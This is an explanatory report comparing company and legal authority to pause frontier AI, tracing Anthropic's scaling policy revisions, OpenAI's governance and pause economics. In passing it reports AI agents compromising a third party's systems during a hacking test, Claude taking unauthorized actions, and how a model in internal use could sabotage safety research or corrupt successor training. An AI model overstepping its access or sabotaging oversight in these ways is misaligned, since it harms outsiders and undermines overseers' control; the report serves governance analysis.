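# Who Can Pause Advanced AI: Company Authority and Binding Law Compared

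## What it takes to stop an AI system

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the training, internal use or release of an AI model, with some condition for resuming. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws identify by computing power, developer revenue or capability. Either the company that builds a model or a government can order a halt, and both happened in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend Fable 5, which had been public for only a few days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In August, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped some of its own training for two weeks after a security incident, a decision it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

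The government's order halted a model that customers were already using, while OpenAI's halt applied to models still in training. OpenAI could end its halt whenever it judged its safeguards ready.

### The stages of a model's life

A developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing and code. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of a modern model's skill at long jobs such as programming comes from this second stage. A developer can halt either kind of run and keep a saved copy of the model, so stopping delays training and leaves chips idle but does not destroy the work already done.

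The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model in its own work, including to build the next model. The most advanced systems often go through this stage before any customer sees them, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and it can begin before training has finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development, and that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

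A developer may then choose a limited release to selected organisations before general release to the public. After release, the only way left to stop the model is to recall it. A developer can switch the model off for everyone if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because anyone who downloaded them can keep running a copy.

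A halt on general release does not stop a company from keeping the model, using it internally or training a successor with its help. That help may be substantial. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from its Mythos Preview model. They also describe how, out of public view, a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that an intruder has tampered with, could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data.

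The incident behind OpenAI's August halt shows that AI systems can cause harm before release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI agents taking a test of hacking skill compromised a third party's systems. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented this. If that is right, the research environment was less protected than the released products, and a rule that applied only to release would not have covered the incident.

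### Company rules and law

Stop power is the recognised authority to order a halt. A company's own rules may give it to the chief executive, the board, a safety committee or sometimes a single officer. Outsiders can easily misread who holds it, because a committee that reviews a model's dangers may only have the right to advise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's safety advisers. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

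Governments can stop a model in several ways. A legislature can pass a statute that forbids an activity or sets conditions on it. A regulator can issue an order against a particular company, as happened with Fable 5. A court can grant an injunction, which orders a company to do or stop doing something, but only after someone brings a case. All of these bind a company even if it wants to continue. A company can also halt its own model on the day it decides to, without any legal grounds, but the people who ordered the halt can usually lift it just as quickly.

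The reach of a legal halt depends on its wording. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined more than 20 legal texts for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and concluded that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover a company's internal use as well as public release. A court could reject that reading.

In a mixed form, the company writes the promise and the law enforces it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The state does not choose the point at which a model must stop. A company that promised to halt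 at a given level of danger risks a penalty if it continues, while one that promised only to consider halting has very little to violate, so the law could give companies a reason to write weaker promises.

Pause capacity is the power to stop a model together with the information, speed and enforcement needed to make a halt happen and last. The easiest part to compare is probably how long news of a problem takes to reach someone with authority. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary summons the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under SB 53, a large developer sends California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or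 on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. An official with full legal power to stop a model who relied on those summaries could learn of the danger weeks too late.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promise

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, a company names a capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to particular protections once a model has it. The company also commits to waiting if those protections are not ready. A conditional promise like this, made in advance, is called a precommitment.

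Companies differ on what they would halt while they wait. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA for development alone, and Cohere had neither. The reason for separating the two is fairly clear in G42's framework. G42 restricts deployment if its protections against misuse fall short, and pauses further development if its protections against theft fall short, because a model that could be stolen is dangerous even before it is deployed.

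Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a strict standard for a young field, and they graded the documents rather than the companies' conduct. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

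The closest thing to an industry-wide promise to stop is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

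The promise is strong on its face and covers development as well as release, but other parts of the same text weaken it. Each company set its own thresholds, with outside input only "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Signatories could change their approach as long as they gave public reasons. The commitments were voluntary, so nobody gained the power to penalise a breach. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report ahead of the summit, welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

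The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but late that year eight of the twenty still had not, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes two of the eight, recording that IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI on its devices. The French company Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no framework of their own when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

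The leading developers' actions matter more for the prospects of a pause. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute wants stricter limits on AI, and its grades are the judgements of a seven-person panel, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' documents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, but no company offered to go first.

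Yet OpenAI held back its Astra model that August without waiting for anyone. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that has weakened its promise to pause may still do so, but it is much harder for outsiders to count on that.

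### Six questions to ask of any stop

The Future of Life Institute observed that the conditional pause proposals of 2026 did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met. Company rules and laws often have the same gaps, and six questions help to find them.

An invented case shows why each one matters. Suppose that a company called Larkfield is two weeks from launching a model when its testers discover that the model can, with no human help, take over the control software of a simulated water plant. Larkfield's engineers have been using the model for two months to write code for its successor. (OpenAI was in a roughly similar position in August 2026, when it concluded one evening that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber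 capabilities* (2026).)

1. Who can order the stop? Larkfield's safety committee can recommend a delay, but only the chief executive can order one. If a regulator also has that power, the chief executive's reluctance matters less.
2. Which stages does it reach? The chief executive postpones the launch. The engineers keep using the model every day, and the successor's training run continues.
3. What triggers it? Larkfield's framework calls for a halt if a model can "seriously threaten critical infrastructure". The sales team points out that the plant was a simulation and that real plants have human operators. With a trigger this vague, the test result only starts an argument.
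4. Who sees the evidence? Five testers and their manager have the results. The board meets next month, and the regulator will get a summary at the end of the quarter.
5. Who can override or rewrite the rule? The chief executive could accept the risk and launch anyway. Larkfield could also publish a new version of its framework, with a higher threshold, before the launch date. Frequent revision is normal, and often reasonable, because understanding of the risks changes: METR's *Published company policies* has nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. One of the people responsible for that policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, even though readers could easily get the impression that the company had tied its own hands.
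6. How does the stop end? Larkfield's engineers might build a filter that blocks such attacks, and the committee might approve it after ten days of testing. Or a rival might launch a similar model, and Larkfield might decide that waiting no longer protects anybody. In that event the halt ends although nothing about the model has become safer.

Larkfield's chief executive had complete stop power from the first day. The company had pause capacity only if the testers' manager passed the results up in time and the company kept the halt in place after a competitor's announcement. A government with full legal power to block the launch would have done no better unless the law also required Larkfield to report the test results before the launch date.

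## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

Larkfield could have raised its own threshold before the launch date. Anthropic's real history is less crude. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It then revised its rules on pausing several times, often for sensible reasons, and withdrew the promise in February 2026. It still delayed a training run in November 2026.

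### What the 2023 policy required

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. It showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic took to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could reach level 3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help.

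Level 3 required Anthropic to have strong protections against theft before it trained such a model, and strong protections against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet these requirements.

Anthropic planned to test for the next level each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months in any case. (Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods.) It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trip them well before it was truly dangerous. If a model tripped one and the protections against theft were not ready, training stopped while staff analysed the risk. What came next depended on the analysis:

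- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write a better one and amend the policy before training continued.
- If the model was close to the next level, training stayed stopped until the company had defined that level and built its protections against theft.
- If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether to delete them.

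These rules required a pause if a model crossed a test threshold before protections were ready, with no separate decision needed. After testing, Anthropic still had discretion over how to interpret the results and whether to amend the policy.

The board of directors had to approve any amendment to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could advise but not veto. Anthropic set up the Trust as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic announced the policy, it compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Regulators set much of the standard in those industries, whereas Anthropic's own directors could change its policy.

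Anthropic considered the pressures that a pause would create and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. It said it might substantially loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and then in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it ruled out lowering a model's safety level merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since that would lead to a "race to the bottom".

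### From small changes to a rewrite

The next full version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to argue, with evidence, that a model was well short of a threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a reasonable point about the science, but the change also meant that the directors no longer helped decide which test results would count as a warning.

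Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page how well it complied in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to give the promised safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the lapses or checking that judgement.

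By May 2025 Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as above a threshold unless the company could show it was safely below. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final judgement. They had to tell the board and the Trust if they decided to go ahead, but neither body had to agree. If the required protections were late, the same two people could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance. Anthropic expected that, with these measures, it would rarely need harsher steps such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights. The policy still included the promise to pause, under which Anthropic would not train a model as capable as one that needed level 3 security until that security was in place.

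Anthropic's position on competitors, however, had almost reversed. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might now lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the danger. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards to its models, Anthropic also shortened the list of attackers that level 3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger from weapons came mainly from many people getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing the model. This may well be right, but the company was still changing the standard in the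 month it had to meet it.

The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company published a complete rewrite of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier idea that certain abilities call for certain safeguards moved largely into the industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

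Two promises to delay development and deployment remained. Both depend on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the model's risks are under control, and the delay will last until Anthropic's safety measures match theirs.

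Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, but that is roughly how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the race in 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decisions under the 2026 policy, but both the board and the Trust must now approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already as dangerous. Under the 2025 rules, they were only informed of such decisions. This check is weakened because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation, presumably including whether the argument about rivals played a major role. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the Trust request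 outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust now has better information and, in one situation, something close to a veto, but it cannot order a halt on its own initiative.

Much of what Anthropic now promises is to publish information. It issues a risk report every three to six months. If it decides between reports that a model in internal use poses significant new risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them. Anthropic could use the model to help build its successor during that time.

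The February text left unclear whether a "highly capable" model was one that doubles the pace of AI progress or one that doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. Under the productivity reading, the fourfold gain it reported for Mythos Preview would have easily passed the threshold. The clarification is defensible, because researchers who work twice as fast do not double progress if they have no more computing power for experiments. However, Anthropic was interpreting a threshold that binds Anthropic itself, and it described the change as minor.

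### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In the post that accompanied the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

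Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found its thresholds much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little headway in Washington. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

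These rested on the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face this situation, though it conceded in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

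Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest, and several critics have acknowledged this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, was one of them. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that ending the experiment was better than pretending it worked. He accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to do this, but he thought the old promise had value because the company had treated breaking it as a serious step. From now on, he wrote, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." This goes a little too far, since the two conditional delays and the duty to publish risk reports are commitments, but it is nearly true of pausing for a company in a close race.

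Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a different criticism. He argued to Axios, in remarks repeated in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is hard to test, but Anthropic did cite slow government action as a reason to weaken its promise, even though the industry as a whole had some influence over how quickly governments acted.

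The dispute returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as evidence. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures don't show whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, but the charge of inconsistency is serious because Anthropic's defence of racing depends on its being more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.

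### An illustrative example with two developers

Anthropic's argument is about how total risk changes when one careful company stops, and a small example can test it. The starting figures come from Roger Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dearnaley supposed that Anthropic's leaders might see an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and 60% if a rival does. All the figures here are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

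Suppose two developers, Northgate and Sable, are close to building an extremely powerful model. If Northgate rushes, its model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Sable rushes, the chance is 40%. Six months of extra safety work would cut these chances to 10% and 20%. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | Neither pauses | Only Northgate pauses | Only Sable pauses | Both pause |
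|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level race, and only the first model matters | 30% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Northgate nine months ahead, and only the first model matters | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Both models matter, whoever is first | 52% | 46% | 36% | 28% |

In a level race, each company has an even chance of finishing first, so with no pause the risk is 30%, the average of 20% and 40%. If Northgate pauses alone, Sable will certainly finish first and the risk rises to 40%. Anthropic fears this case, and on these numbers it is right to.

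If Northgate is nine months ahead, it can take six months for safety and still finish first, so a pause by Northgate alone halves the risk from 20% to 10%. Most real leads are less certain. Suppose Northgate would certainly win if it kept going, but has a chance *q* of losing its lead during a pause, in which case the risk is 40%. The risk with a pause is then 10% × (1 − *q*) + 40% × *q*, which is below 20% as long as *q* is less than one third. A company could therefore reasonably pause with a fairly uncertain lead.

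The bottom row assumes that every model can do damage, not only the first, for instance by escaping during a test or breaking into someone's systems. If neither company pauses, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. If Northgate pauses alone, the chance falls to 46%. Anthropic's 2023 footnote fits this row, where a rival's recklessness is no excuse because one's own model adds to the danger. Its 2026 reasoning fits the top row. Much of the disagreement over the pledge is about which row describes the world, and the answer may differ from one danger to another. Hacking incidents during testing look more like the bottom row. Whether the first company to reach superhuman AI gains a lasting advantage is far more speculative.

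In the top row, a pause by Sable alone would cut the risk from 30% to 20%, so Sable, the less careful company, ought to stop. But Sable's managers probably believe that they are the careful ones. With the figures swapped, they reach the same conclusion about themselves as Northgate's managers do, so both companies can race with a clear conscience.

Both companies would prefer the last column, which resembles the coordinated pause that Anthropic called for in June 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported. But each has to trust the other to stop. Suppose Northgate would accept up to ten percentage points of extra risk to turn an even chance of finishing first into a certainty. If the companies are level and agree to pause, Northgate would raise the total risk from 15% to 20% by breaking the agreement. That five-point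 increase is less than the ten points it would accept, so Northgate would gain by breaking the agreement. Sable's managers can do the same sum, so they have no reason to stop.

A penalty of more than five points would change the result, because Northgate would then do better by keeping its promise, and Sable would know it. If Northgate's own board can rewrite the policy, the only penalty is embarrassment. Even that may be slight, since a company that publishes a new version before departing from the old one can truthfully say it never broke its rules. Anthropic did suffer some reputational damage in February, which suggests that a voluntary promise has some force, but the damage was not enough to make the company keep its promise.

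### Holding back without a rule

Anthropic has restrained itself several times since it dropped the pledge. In April 2026, because of a leap in its Claude Mythos Preview model's hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The caution therefore had some basis, though the size of the danger was open to dispute.

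Anthropic's February policy set four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None concerned hacking, so the company made its decision to limit access to Mythos outside its own safety framework and could have decided the opposite without breaking a promise. The limit did not restrict Anthropic's own use of Mythos. It lasted about two months for models of that class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Days later, the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 offline. In October, within six months of Anthropic's decision, Google put a similar limit on its Gemini 4 Argon model.

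Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. But on 1 September the company disclosed that it had paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills after three incidents it had disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its own tests. It had also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement.

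Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The largest of these decisions came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment (training a model to act on the intentions and values its developers want) and better security than the company had at the time. He wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident.

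This is very close to what the 2023 policy would have required. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and stopped until they were, though it was free not to. Version 3.1 of the policy stated in April that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the November delay was based on that discretion.

Customers kept using the existing models during the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research inside the company had continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. The delay applies to pretraining, so the company can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

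Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company that wanted the time for safety would take demanding steps like these, although Anthropic could have taken most of them without delaying anything.

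Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. Anthropic alone makes that judgement, and a competitor's launch could also influence it without anyone outside the company knowing.

Some readers doubted that there was much of a pause. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham that the chief executive had announced so publicly. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders cannot choose between them without seeing the original training schedule. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who might be able to settle the question if the company lets them see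 the schedule and publish their findings.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety and security work can go ahead immediately. Amodei describes the wait as experimental and as a small first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He wants a law requiring a longer wait.

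The 14-day wait applies to internal use, which limited release does not restrict. Its effect will depend on when the 14 days start. If they start only when training ends, Anthropic would need a separate rule to cover earlier use, and its staff began using Mythos before training ended. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

Amodei wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because he believed AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz had a more basic doubt, because he saw no explanation of why Amodei expected the company to notice if he was wrong, or to stop once it had. The 2023 policy was at least an attempt to address this, since it named tests in advance and stated what would follow if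 a model triggered them.

### What a delay costs a listed company

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost progress equals about three months of progress in 2025. The real loss should be smaller because some research continues.

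The filings for Anthropic's stock market listing allow a rough estimate of the revenue lost to the delay. In a securities filing of 2 November, the company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and about 47% higher than in the second quarter. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 19% over six weeks. If all of this growth depends on new models and the delay pushes all of it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, or a little under $3 billion in a quarter the size of the third. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models, and the loss would begin only when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

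Anthropic can afford a short halt. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A much longer halt would be harder. The company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and it owes much of that money whether or not it is training a new model. It had also made an operating loss of $567 million. Its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, but even at 47%, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, and the company has presumably planned for a good part of that growth. The 2026 policy has no counterpart to the 2023 promise to manage the company's finances so that it could support a pause, and the spending commitments suggest why that promise would now be difficult to keep.

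Pressure from public shareholders cannot explain why Anthropic gave up its pledge, because it did so nine months before the listing. Such pressure could still make the company less willing to stop in the future, since public shareholders see the results every quarter and can sell as soon as a delay is announced. The November delay, which came 11 days after the listing, did not set off a sell-off, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other factors may have moved the price that day, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

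A listing may even help in one respect, because a listed company that misleads investors about something as important as its next product risks lawsuits and penalties. Announcing a sham delay is therefore probably riskier now than before. These disclosure rules protect the accuracy of what Anthropic tells the market, which is different from protecting the public. A shareholder who lost money because the delay was fake might have a claim, but no shareholder could use the rules to make Anthropic wait longer.

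Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Trust's role in choosing directors is meant to keep the board mindful of that purpose. Neither arrangement requires a pause, but both make it easier for directors who want one to justify it. The directors will have a case to consider in January, when Anthropic will either start the postponed run or explain to its new shareholders why it has not.

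## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

Anthropic's Trust can choose directors and ask for outside reviews, but it cannot order a halt. OpenAI's directors have more formal power. A nonprofit board controls the business, and since September 2024 a committee of directors has had the authority to delay a model's release. In November 2023, however, the board dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days.

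### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary, headed by Sam Altman, that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no direct say in the company's governance, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, so formally nobody could overrule the board.

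On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the directors, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

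Most of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him, and investors pushed to reinstate him. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

The directors had full legal power, and nobody defeated it in court. Their attempt to use it failed because the employees who made the company valuable could all leave at once, and a rich partner was ready to hire them. A board that wants to use such power needs enough of the staff to stay.

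The crisis tested the board's power over a chief executive but not its ability to stop a model, because the directors did not halt any training run or product. Safety was part of the background, but the board gave Altman's lack of candour as its reason for dismissing him. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited a Reuters report that researchers had warned the board of an AI breakthrough shortly before the dismissal. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, testified that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News.

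Staff would probably have reacted less strongly to a delay of a few weeks than to the loss of their leader. A year-long halt might have set off the same revolt, since it would have threatened the value of their shares while rivals were hiring. Staff opinion may have shifted since then. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some staff might therefore support a board that ordered a halt now.

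### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to oversee his own work.

In September 2024 the board made the committee independent and removed Altman from it. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

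The board's committee had real power to stop a model, but only at one stage of the model's life cycle. The board had given the committee this power and could have taken it back.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

That changed in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, partly to raise money more easily. State attorneys general enforce the law requiring a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported that in September the two attorneys general warned the board that safety "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". In October they let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments.

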